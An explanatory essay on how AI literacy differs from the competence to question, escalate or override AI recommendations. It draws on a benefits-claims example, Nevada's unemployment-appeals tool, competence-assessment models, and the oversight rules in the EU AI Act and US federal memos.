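# AI literacy and the competence to supervise AI-supported decisions

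## What supervising an AI-supported decision involves

In an AI-supported decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a recommendation, a score or a draft, while a person remains responsible for the result. A radiologist makes such a decision when signing a report after software has marked a suspicious shadow, as does a bank employee when approving a loan that a model has scored. The person who checks the system's output supervises it, whatever their job title. Lawmakers use the term "human oversight" for the arrangements that let people monitor, correct or stop such a system.

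Supervising an AI-supported decision requires two abilities that people often treat as one. AI literacy is general knowledge and skill concerning what AI systems do, how to use them, and their limits and risks. Competence to supervise is the ability to question, escalate or override AI outputs correctly in one's own job. Questioning an output means examining it to judge whether it is likely to be wrong. Escalating means passing a doubtful case to someone with more knowledge or authority, and overriding means replacing or disregarding the output. Doing these things correctly matters because a supervisor who overrides everything lets no AI error through but also rejects every correct output, which makes the supervision useless.

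### One claim, from recommendation to signature

A benefits officer, for example, decides claims for unemployment benefit with the help of an AI system. The system reads each file before she does and recommends approval or refusal, with a short summary of the reasons. She signs the decision. In one case, the system recommends refusing a warehouse worker's claim on the ground that he resigned and that people who resign without good cause do not qualify.

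The officer first looks at what the system recommends, which facts it relies on and which rule it cites. She can catch some errors here, such as a rule that no longer applies or a reason that does not support the conclusion. This summary reads well, cites a real rule and contains neither of these errors.

She then compares the summary with the file. Checking what the summary contains is fairly easy, since she can compare the resignation date it gives with the one on the resignation letter. Checking for what it leaves out is harder, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. Here, the summary omits a doctor's letter that the man attached to his claim form, advising him to stop lifting heavy loads. Under her agency's rules, leaving a job on medical advice counts as good cause.

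If the letter predates the resignation and concerns this job, she should override the recommendation, approve the claim and record why. If the letter has no date, or the rules do not settle whether the man should first have asked for lighter work, she should escalate the case to a senior colleague. If the letter concerns an old injury that had healed before he took the job, she should accept the recommendation, and the check will have taken her a few minutes.

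In each version the officer uses one general fact about AI, that summaries can omit things. She also needs to know much that has nothing to do with AI, including what counts as good cause, whom to ask, and where her own authority ends. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone working with an AI assistant must be able to tell which decisions are theirs and which are someone else's, even when the assistant confidently offers to make them.

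Nevada has built a similar arrangement for appeals against unemployment-benefit decisions, using technology from Google. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process. The hearing takes place by video, and the AI system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. It then recommends a decision to an appeals referee, who verifies the findings. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, stresses that referees keep full authority over every decision.

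It is easier to give a referee authority over an AI tool's ruling than to ensure that the referee catches its errors. When Nevada's unemployment agency tried its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults have been fixed. The contract with Google set a success rate of 90 percent, as judged by state workers, and the state hopes for somewhat better. At 90 percent, one ruling in ten would reach a referee with an error, and the referee would not know which one. The tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the agency expects human review to add 10 to 30 more. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, worries about how reviewers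 will treat the tool over time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Daly fears what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when contrary information is at hand. For example, a driver may follow the navigation system past a clearly visible "road closed" sign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may show this bias because they overlook cues that signal an error, regard the system as better than their own judgement, or prefer mental shortcuts. The bias can also lead users to miss a problem they could have found themselves because the system did not flag it, as the benefits officer might with the missing letter.

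Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. It is the mistake itself, rather than a tendency that may lead to one. Someone over-relies on software when their phone "corrects" a colleague's surname into a common noun and they send the message anyway. Lawyers did so with more serious consequences when they filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) discusses that brief and distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The distinction matters in an office because an officer who thoroughly distrusts the system may still sign a wrong refusal when the queue is long and checking takes time. An officer who trusts it far too much may come to no harm on a day when its recommendations happen to be right.

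Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting AI advice that is right. A driver whose navigation system once sent her down a farm track ignores its next warning of a traffic jam and gets stuck in it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people may under-rely on AI because they overestimate their own abilities or because earlier errors have made them distrust the system. Researchers call this avoidance of accurate automated advice "algorithm aversion". The older literature on automation, such as aircraft and factory controls, calls relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse".

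Over-reliance and under-reliance on the system can both harm claimants. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can refuse a claimant who qualifies or pay one who does not, and an officer who overrules a sound recommendation can do the same. The number of overrides is therefore weak evidence of an officer's skill, since a high count may result from skill at spotting errors, a poor AI system or stubbornness. Peh and colleagues conclude that a test of this skill should measure both the AI errors a person catches and the correct output they leave unchanged.

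### Knowing, showing and doing

Medical educators faced a similar difficulty long before AI, with doctors who pass examinations and then have to treat patients. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, the psychologist George Miller (1990) sorted the evidence into four levels, which textbooks show as a pyramid. At the base a person "knows", then "knows how", then "shows how", and at the top "does". Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, draws the important distinction between "does" and the three levels below it. Multiple-choice papers, simulations and practical examinations all test the lower levels because they are artificial situations, while "does" concerns what happens in normal practice.

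The benefits officer can stand on any of these levels:

- **Knows.** She can state that AI summaries sometimes omit documents. A quiz is enough to establish this.
- **Knows how.** Given a written description of a case, she can explain how she would check the recommendation against the file.
- **Shows how.** In a training room she works through practice files, some with errors that the trainer has planted, and separates the bad recommendations from the good.
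- **Does.** She does the same on a Thursday afternoon with real claimants waiting and no examiner in the room.

The definition of the top level requires that no examiner be present. Norcini notes that observation at this level has to be routine or covert, because otherwise the work becomes a test again. An officer who knows that today's batch contains planted errors will probably read it more carefully than usual.

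As a first approximation, AI literacy belongs mostly to the two lower levels of the pyramid and competence to supervise to the two upper ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes nearly this arrangement for surgeons in training. The base is an understanding of what AI can do and how it fails, and the second level is the ability to form one's own plan and compare it with the AI's. At the third level, "shows how", the trainee accepts or overrides AI advice in a simulation and justifies the choice. At the top, the surgeon uses AI accountably at work and can also manage without it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Health Informatics and Information Education* (Houser, Flite and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pyramid to students who will manage health records. It argues that many courses stop at too low a level, so students learn the vocabulary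 of AI but are not ready to evaluate a tool in a real workflow.

The placement is provisional, partly because definitions of AI literacy vary so much. *Artificial Intelligence as a Core Public Health Competency* defines it as the ability to understand, use, monitor and critically evaluate AI applications in a given professional context. That definition covers much of what a supervisor does, so literacy in this sense extends to the higher levels of the pyramid. Each level also need not depend on the one below it. An officer who has never taken a course on AI may find the doctor's letter because she always opens the attachments, while a colleague who could lecture on the failings of language models may miss it because he leaves them unopened.

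Miller's pyramid is still useful because it shows where an inference begins. van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, hold that any one form of assessment assesses only one level of it. Anyone who reads a quiz score as evidence of how someone performs at work is therefore inferring from the bottom level to the top. That inference may be justified, but it needs evidence beyond the score. Preferring to watch people at work also calls for some caution, since Norcini called it a "sensible but still unproved" assumption that such assessments reflect routine performance much better than tests do.

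### Certificates, certifications and licences

An employer usually has a credential on file, and credentials differ in what they establish. A certificate of completion proves that someone finished a course. A person earns a certification by passing an independent assessment against a stated standard, and usually has to renew it. A licence to practise is legal permission to do the job.

The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010), guidance from an American body that sets standards for credentialing organisations, distinguishes certificates of attendance from "assessment-based" certificates. A certificate of attendance shows that the holder was present and perhaps took part, but not whether they learned anything. The holder of an assessment-based certificate must also pass a test at the end, but the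 test covers only what the course set out to teach, so it won't cover overriding a recommendation unless the course did.

Certification reverses the order of work. According to the institute, the certifying body first formally studies the job, derives the required knowledge and skills from that study, and then assesses candidates regardless of where they learned. The credential lapses unless the holder meets the renewal requirements. This approach could help a benefits officer, since a study of her job should identify the missing attachment as something that goes wrong. But the institute also wants assessments to be standardised, secure and proctored, which makes results comparable between candidates but keeps the assessment below Miller's top level. The institute says certifying bodies should tell the public "what inferences can properly be made regarding those who hold the certification."

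The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a licence as a credential awarded by a government agency that gives legal authority to work in an occupation, whereas a certification comes from a non-governmental body and indicates that someone has the knowledge or skill for a specific job. A credential's name is not a reliable guide to its type. American states may call teachers' credentials certifications, but the Bureau classes them as licences because state governments issue them and many teaching jobs legally require them. It is also safer to judge a credential in AI by who set the test and what the candidate had to do than by its name.

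### What employers and regulators can see

AI training is easy to measure. In Britain, 35% of businesses with at least ten employees use AI, and 11% report that more than half their workforce has received AI-related training, according to official figures in Onrec's *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* (2026). Employers can raise the second figure by buying courses, and regulators can check attendance records. But course providers recognise that attendance is not enough. Gray Mytton of NCFE, an education charity that has launched two workplace AI qualifications, told Onrec that workers need to be able to challenge what AI gives them and decide whether it is accurate.

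Whether they would do so is much harder to see. In 2025, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation listed four measures of its appeals tool's impact: turnaround time, timeliness against a federal benchmark, consistency between cases, and the centralisation of data. None of these measures how often a referee correctly rejected a recommendation. The Nevada Independent later described the tool as still weeks away from use.

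Such a count would be difficult in any office. The record contains a recommendation and a signature whether the benefits officer accepts a correct refusal or misses the doctor's letter and accepts a wrong one. People discover the error only if the claimant appeals or someone reopens the file, and a claimant who was wrongly paid has little reason to ask for either.

A certificate in AI shows only that an officer took the course. The employer still needs to know whether that officer is more likely than a colleague without the certificate to notice the missing letter, and no more likely to overrule the system when it is right.

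## How frameworks and laws define AI literacy

The content of an AI literacy course depends on which of several definitions its designers use. Education researchers wrote the early definitions, and international organisations and governments have since added their own. The European Union has also made AI literacy a legal duty for organisations that build or use AI. Most definitions cover both knowing about AI and judging its output, but few cover what a person should do after concluding that an output is wrong.

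### The academic definitions

Many researchers build on a definition of AI literacy that Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) summarises it as a set of competencies that let people understand how AI works, evaluate AI technologies critically, and communicate and work with AI effectively. Later frameworks include ethics more explicitly.

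Evaluating a technology is a different task from evaluating one of its outputs. A benefits officer might rightly conclude that summarising software is unreliable on long files, but still not notice that its summary of the claim in front of her leaves out a doctor's letter.

Ng and colleagues (2021) sorted AI literacy into four dimensions, "know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues". Hossain explains that the first three follow Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning aims from remembering facts to creating something new, and that ethics applies to all three. Evaluation is therefore near the top of the scheme, and a short course that stops before evaluation can still teach much of what Ng and colleagues call AI literacy. A later framework by Allen and Kendeou (2024) makes evaluation a separate component, alongside knowledge, collaboration, contextualisation,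 autonomy and ethics.

### Frameworks for schools and workplaces

In June 2026, the OECD and the European Commission published *Empowering learners for the age of AI*, a framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD's abstract describes AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that enable learners to understand AI systems, "critically evaluate their outputs" and use them ethically and creatively.

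Rowe (2026), announcing the framework, lists its four domains: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Ethical questions come up in all four. Jeremie Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, a summary he drafted with AI agents, places evaluating outputs under Engage with AI. Manage AI covers deciding whether a task needs AI, dividing the work between person and system, and monitoring the use of AI during the work.

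Manage AI comes closest to supervision. Rowe stresses that learners should be able to decide when not to use AI, and that refusing it can be a responsible choice. A pupil can refuse AI by writing an essay without a chatbot, but an officer who overrides a recommendation rejects only one output of a tool her employer chose, and she will probably have to use it again on the next file.

For adults, the US Department of Labor (2026) issued voluntary guidance in February 2026. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* describes AI literacy as "a foundational set of competencies" for using and evaluating AI responsibly. It focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Two of its five content areas, understanding AI principles and exploring AI uses, mainly cover knowledge. The other three are directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and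 using it responsibly.

The department describes evaluation in unusual detail. It says workers should check claims against trusted sources, ask whether the output covers the whole task, look for missing steps and faulty assumptions, and apply their own expertise. A benefits officer who did all this would have a fair chance of finding the missing letter if she treated the attachments as a trusted source and checked the output against them.

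Once workers have checked an AI output, the Department of Labor expects them to use, refine or revise it. That suits someone who asked a chatbot for a draft and can fix it. But a supervisor who sees that an AI system has wrongly recommended a refusal has to reject the recommendation, or refer it to someone else if in doubt. The framework includes knowing how to report the misuse of AI, but not how to refer a doubtful case. Its focus on generative AI leaves another gap, because a bank employee can't check a credit score by comparing sentences with a source.

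The department calls AI literacy a baseline and expects many roles to need more than its framework covers. It tells employers that they may have to define the skills and depth of knowledge for each role.

The academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller prefer the term "AI fluency" and divide it into delegation, description, discernment and diligence. The Capability Institute uses the same four headings in its own competency framework. It defines delegation as setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to involve AI, and description as telling the system what one wants and within what limits. Discernment is "accurately assessing the quality, relevance, and appropriateness of AI outputs", and diligence is taking active responsibility for how one uses AI and for what happens to its outputs.

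This wording covers more of what supervision requires. The word "accurately" sets a standard, so a person who examines every output but reaches the wrong verdict has not shown discernment. Diligence also includes responsibility for the consequences of the verdict. But a person can take responsibility for a wrong decision, as when an officer accepts full responsibility for a refusal she should have overridden.

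The table sorts the parts of each scheme by subject. The last column gives the closest match in each scheme to acting on a judgement about an output.

| Scheme | Knowledge | Use | Evaluation | Ethics | Nearest to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko | How AI works | Communicating and working with AI | AI technologies | Less explicit | None beyond evaluation |
| Ng and colleagues | Know and understand | Use and apply | Evaluate and create | Ethical issues | None beyond evaluation |
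| OECD and European Union | How AI systems work | Creating with AI, dividing work with it | AI outputs | In every domain | Deciding not to use AI |
| US Department of Labor | AI principles and uses | Directing AI | Accuracy, completeness, logic, fitness for the task | Responsible use | Revising an output, remaining accountable for it |
| Dakan and Feller | No separate part | Delegation, description | Discernment | Diligence | Responsibility for what happens to outputs |

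### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Union was the first jurisdiction to impose a binding duty of AI literacy across the whole economy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. The duty comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act applies both to "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and to "deployers", which use them, such as a benefits agency that buys a recommendation system.

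Article 3(56) of the EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" needed for an "informed deployment" of AI and for awareness of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can do. The definition covers providers, deployers and the people whom the systems affect, and what each of them needs depends on their rights and obligations under the Act. The marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

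The definition includes knowledge and use, and awareness of harm covers part of what other schemes put under ethics. It leaves out evaluating outputs. "Deployment" most naturally means putting a system to use. A benefits agency makes an informed deployment if it knows what the system can do, where it tends to fail and whom it may harm. The definition does not mention the later decisions made with the system, such as the one on the warehouse worker's claim.

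Others interpret the term more broadly. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, includes "the ability to question outputs, recognise limitations, and act responsibly". An employer that adopts this as a training aim will probably train people better. But it goes beyond the wording of Article 3(56), so a course designed around the legal definition may not teach anyone to question an output.

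### Article 4 before and after July 2026

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty covered their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. Providers and deployers had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the systems, and on whom.

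The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article with effect from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, considering the same factors. Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

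The old wording required measures aimed at a result, although "to their best extent" meant the result did not have to be guaranteed. An agency whose staff finished a course understanding nothing had some reason to ask whether it had done enough. The new wording requires suitable effort, so the same agency can now comply with Article 4 if it chose the course sensibly for its staff and systems, even if one officer learned little.

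The regulation's reasons appear in a recital, the explanatory part of an EU law. According to the recital, experience had shown that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden of compliance, particularly for smaller firms. The European Union nevertheless calls AI literacy a strategic priority, whatever the legal duties and penalties. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomes the survival of the duty in a more pragmatic form. It offers courses on the subject, so it had some interest in the outcome.

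The same recital suggests competence frameworks for the Commission and member states to draw on, including the OECD and Commission framework for schools. Workplace guidance may therefore borrow from a framework written for children, which explicitly covers evaluating outputs but naturally does not cover overriding a recommendation at work.

The amendment removed a target for employers, but how much it changed in practice is less clear than the wording suggests. An earlier version of Interface's brief noted that the Act never specified what counted as sufficient, and that the Commission had chosen not to define AI literacy more closely. The European Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025) said that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew. It also gave early August 2026 as the expected start of enforcement by national authorities. The amendment arrived about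 a week before that date.

### What regulators say about certificates

Employers do not need certificates to comply with Article 4, according to the Commission's 2025 answers. An organisation could instead keep an internal record of its training and other guidance.

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, gives the same advice under the amended law. Its *AI literacy* states that the Act does not require standardised training, certificates for taking part in training, or certification of the measures themselves. Employers also need not appoint an AI officer. They may use self-study, workshops or longer programmes, run internally or bought in.

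The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, recommends keeping records of the type of training, its content and duration, and who took part. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Employers therefore have a reason to keep attendance records even though the Act does not require certificates. The regulator also advises employers to evaluate regularly whether the training met its objectives, which is more demanding than keeping records, but it lets them set the objectives.

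The regulator suggests training staff in three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including the general opportunities and risks. They then study the systems their organisation uses, including the technical and legal details. Finally, they receive training for their role on technical, legal or ethical matters. Practice in questioning or overriding outputs could fit into the last stage, but the regulator doesn't list it, and it describes the outline as non-binding.

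Some of the Commission's 2025 answers came closer to addressing supervision. The Commission said that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and that people who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to state falsehoods confidently. It also said that a person checking a system's outputs needed skills suited to that system. People with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate, though this depended on the tool and on their qualification. That is a reasonable rule for literacy but would be a poor one for supervision, because a person supervising decisions about unemployment benefit, for example, needs to know the benefit rules, which a machine learning degree doesn't teach.

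Anyone who consults guidance on Article 4 should check whether it explains the original or the amended wording. The Bundesnetzagentur's page now quotes the amended article in full. According to the reference list in Interface's brief, the Commission updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect. Copies of the 2025 version, including one on the law firm Sidley's website, remain online and still describe a duty to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The advice on certificates is the same in the 2025 Commission text and on the revised Bundesnetzagentur page.

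Interface advises policymakers not to introduce a certification for AI literacy until there is a validated way to measure it, because certification could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

### An officer who accepts everything

Suppose a colleague of the benefits officer has finished an AI course with full marks. He can explain hallucination and how a system trained on past decisions may treat some groups of claimants unfairly. But he signs every recommendation he receives. If he handles 2,000 claims a year and the system is right in nine cases out of ten, he signs 200 wrong decisions annually.

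He easily meets the definition in Article 3(56), because he knows how AI works and is aware of its risks and the harm it can cause. His agency also easily meets Article 4, since it gave him a suitable course and kept a record. He clearly has the knowledge described in Ng and colleagues' scheme, and he uses the system every day.

Whether he can evaluate outputs depends on why he accepts them all. He may not look at the files, or he may look at them but know too little benefits law to realise that leaving a job on medical advice counts as good cause. Or he may find the doctor's letter, correctly judge that the recommendation is wrong, and sign it anyway because an override requires a written explanation and he is forty files behind.

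If he never looks, he falls short of the Department of Labor's framework, under which workers should not treat AI responses as final without review. If he lacks the legal knowledge, he fails any definition that requires him to judge outputs accurately, though another AI course would not help him much. If he finds the letter and signs anyway, he has evaluated the output correctly, even though the claimant loses his benefit, as in the other two cases. Of the schemes in the table, he would clearly be at fault only under those with a strong element of responsibility, such as Dakan and Feller's diligence.

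### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A defender of the broader definitions could answer that this officer isn't AI-literate. Nearly every scheme includes evaluation in AI literacy, and a person who never rejects a wrong output isn't evaluating. On this view, competence to supervise is a high level of AI literacy, and the remedy for poor supervision is more and better literacy training.

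Interface's brief offers a practical version of this view. It divides workplace AI literacy into three levels, each including the ones below. Everyone should have a general awareness of AI and know where to take a concern. People who use AI in their jobs should also be able to verify outputs and know when to escalate. At the highest level, people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, should also be able to recognise malfunctions and know when and how to override the system.

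Hossain's survey of 382 undergraduates gives this view some support. Students' AI skills were related to the kind of reliance they placed on language models, while their beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI were related to how much they relied on the models. If literate people rely on AI more thoughtfully, more literacy might eventually produce good supervisors. But the survey is weak evidence about officials who decide other people's claims, because it measured literacy with a questionnaire and the students were using AI for their own writing.

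AI literacy overlaps with the competence to supervise AI-supported decisions. When supervisors question an output, they are doing what the Department of Labor calls evaluating it, applied to a particular job. There is no sharp line between a worker carefully checking a chatbot's draft and an officer carefully checking an AI system's recommendation.

The claim that AI literacy and the competence to supervise differ only in degree is harder to accept, because it implies that anyone with enough AI literacy would be competent to supervise. Even a professor of machine learning would have to learn benefits law and the agency's procedures before they could decide the warehouse worker's claim.

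One reply is to widen the definition again, so that AI literacy includes the job knowledge a person needs to judge outputs. The Department of Labor takes a step in this direction when it asks workers to apply their own expertise. This broader definition is acceptable, but AI literacy then means something different for a radiologist than for a benefits officer, and no general AI course could teach it to both. Interface's own scheme reflects this in the evidence it requires. A record of awareness training is enough at the lowest level, while people who oversee high-risk systems need a documented assessment of their competence, which the employer repeats at least once a year or when the system changes.

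The choice of definition matters less to an employer than what a particular course tested. A framework may include evaluating outputs while a course based on it tests only vocabulary, and Article 4 does not require the course to test anything. An agency that holds the second officer's certificate would need to see the exam questions to learn whether he had to find an error in an AI output, and the questions would not show what he did after finding one.

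## What competence to supervise consists of

The EU AI Act describes the work of a supervisor more fully than it describes AI literacy. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers everyone who uses AI for an organisation. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems, but they set higher requirements for the people who oversee them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III. These areas include employment, credit, education, justice and eligibility for essential public benefits, so the Act would cover a benefits officer in Europe.

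### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 places its duty on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. Article 14(4), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled" to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Supervisors must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This requirement comes closest to AI literacy, but it concerns one particular system. Knowing that AI summaries can omit things is of limited use to a benefits officer who does not know that her system tends to skip scanned attachments. She can look for such facts in the provider's instructions, which under Article 13 must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances may affect its accuracy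 and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act mentions relying too much on a system but doesn't mention relying too little. It also requires only awareness, which may not be enough, because people who know about the bias may still show it when they are tired. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this the failure that the provision anticipates but cannot prevent.

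The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A loan model's score of 70, for example, could mean that the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, or that the applicant ranks above 70% of applicants. If nearly all applicants repay, someone who ranks above 70% of them is a safe borrower, while someone with a 70% chance of repaying is a poor risk. A bank employee who mistakes the rank for a probability will therefore refuse good customers.

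Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provision on interpreting outputs includes the word "correctly", but this one does not, so the article protects the officer's power to override without setting a standard for how well she uses it.

Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar. This requirement suits a factory robot better than an office, although a benefits officer might need such a power if the system cited a repealed rule in three consecutive files. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems intended to operate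 largely without human involvement.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) restates these points as abilities that oversight staff should have. The Act's wording, however, concerns how the provider supplies the system. A provider could, for instance, list beside each summary the attachments it does not mention. The officer would then easily notice that the summary omits the doctor's letter. She would still have to open the letter and know what medical advice means under the benefit rules, and no provider can build that knowledge into a screen.

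### What the employer must supply

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, such as the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these four terms, but it lists competence and training separately, so an agency that can produce only a course record has evidence of training but not of competence, authority or support.

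Supervisors must have authority in practice as well as on paper. According to Bauer, the European Commission took this view in its draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, which were open for comment until June 2026. Under the draft, a high-risk system stays in that class if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output.

Even supervisors with real authority can face consequences for using it. In an opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the very person the law requires, someone who can override them. An agency can unintentionally discourage overrides, for instance by requiring a written explanation for each override but not for each acceptance.

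Support presumably includes time and colleagues, and both can run out. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would let AI agents do the work with minimal privileges and report back. Rojas works in IT security, and EU law does not bind his department, but a benefits agency with the same shortage could not make up for it by training its remaining officers.

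For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14(5) of the Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two checkers may not be twice as thorough as one, because each may rely on the other.

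None of these duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Until December 2027, Article 26(2) does not prevent a European benefits agency from assigning oversight to someone unfamiliar with benefits rules.

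### The American federal rule

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, has issued two memos on AI, one under President Biden and one under President Trump. Each sets minimum practices for managing risk. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

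The current memo, M-25-21 (2025), applies its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used in this way to decide claims for federal benefits is high-impact. Agencies must give the people who operate such systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the outputs, act on them and manage the risks. The training must be recurring and specific to the system and its use.

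The American rule is stricter than Article 26(2) in one respect, because it explicitly requires agencies to assess operators as well as train them. It does not specify the kind of assessment, so an agency could use anything from a short quiz to observation at work. The rule also binds only federal agencies, while state agencies such as Nevada's decide most claims for unemployment benefit.

The rule also has an exception that could remove the training requirement where it is most needed. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, explained how it applies the memo to hiring. According to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The use then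 does not count as high-impact, so the minimum practices, including training and assessment, do not apply. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must follow the practices or request a waiver where a use remains high-impact.

OPM says that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. According to the trade site Allwork.Space, an official who merely approves a recommendation would not qualify. The exception therefore depends on the official's competence. Yet an agency can avoid the duty to train and assess its reviewers by declaring that they review independently, even though without an assessment it has little evidence that they do.

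Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, raises a related worry in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). AI can summarise and assess a job candidate and recommend a decision, probably with a great deal of influence on the outcome, without the safeguards applying. Anex-Ries still calls the guidance a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions.

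### Standards still in draft

Technical standards may eventually explain what "necessary competence" means. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which is meant to give organisations of all types guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It reached full draft stage in November 2025, and Germany's standards body took public comments on the draft until 16 February 2026. Because it is titled as guidance, it is unlikely to set a pass mark for supervisors.

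A draft European standard on human oversight, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more closely tied to the AI Act. It came out for comment on 30 July 2026 and contains requirements as well as guidance, but CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The German engineering association VDE, describing an earlier plan for the standard, expected it to cover what providers should put in their instructions, including the competence overseers need. The maker of a benefits system would then help define the competence required of the officer who checks it. Providers know best how their systems fail, but they also have a commercial reason to keep the list of requirements short, because a system that only experts can supervise is harder to sell.

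### The conditions for effective oversight

In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for oversight to reduce harm. An overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (the means of knowing the relevant facts), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A benefits officer meets these conditions if she can change the decision, can see and understand the file, can act on her judgement even when tired, and cares more about getting the right result than clearing her queue.

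AI literacy contributes mainly to epistemic access, and it supplies only part of that, because the officer also needs the file and the benefit rules. A course can encourage good intentions but can't guarantee them. McClune mentions contractors whose job was to train OpenAI's models by grading their answers. Several lost their jobs for having AI do the work, according to a press report. They probably knew a good deal about AI but still did not check the answers themselves.

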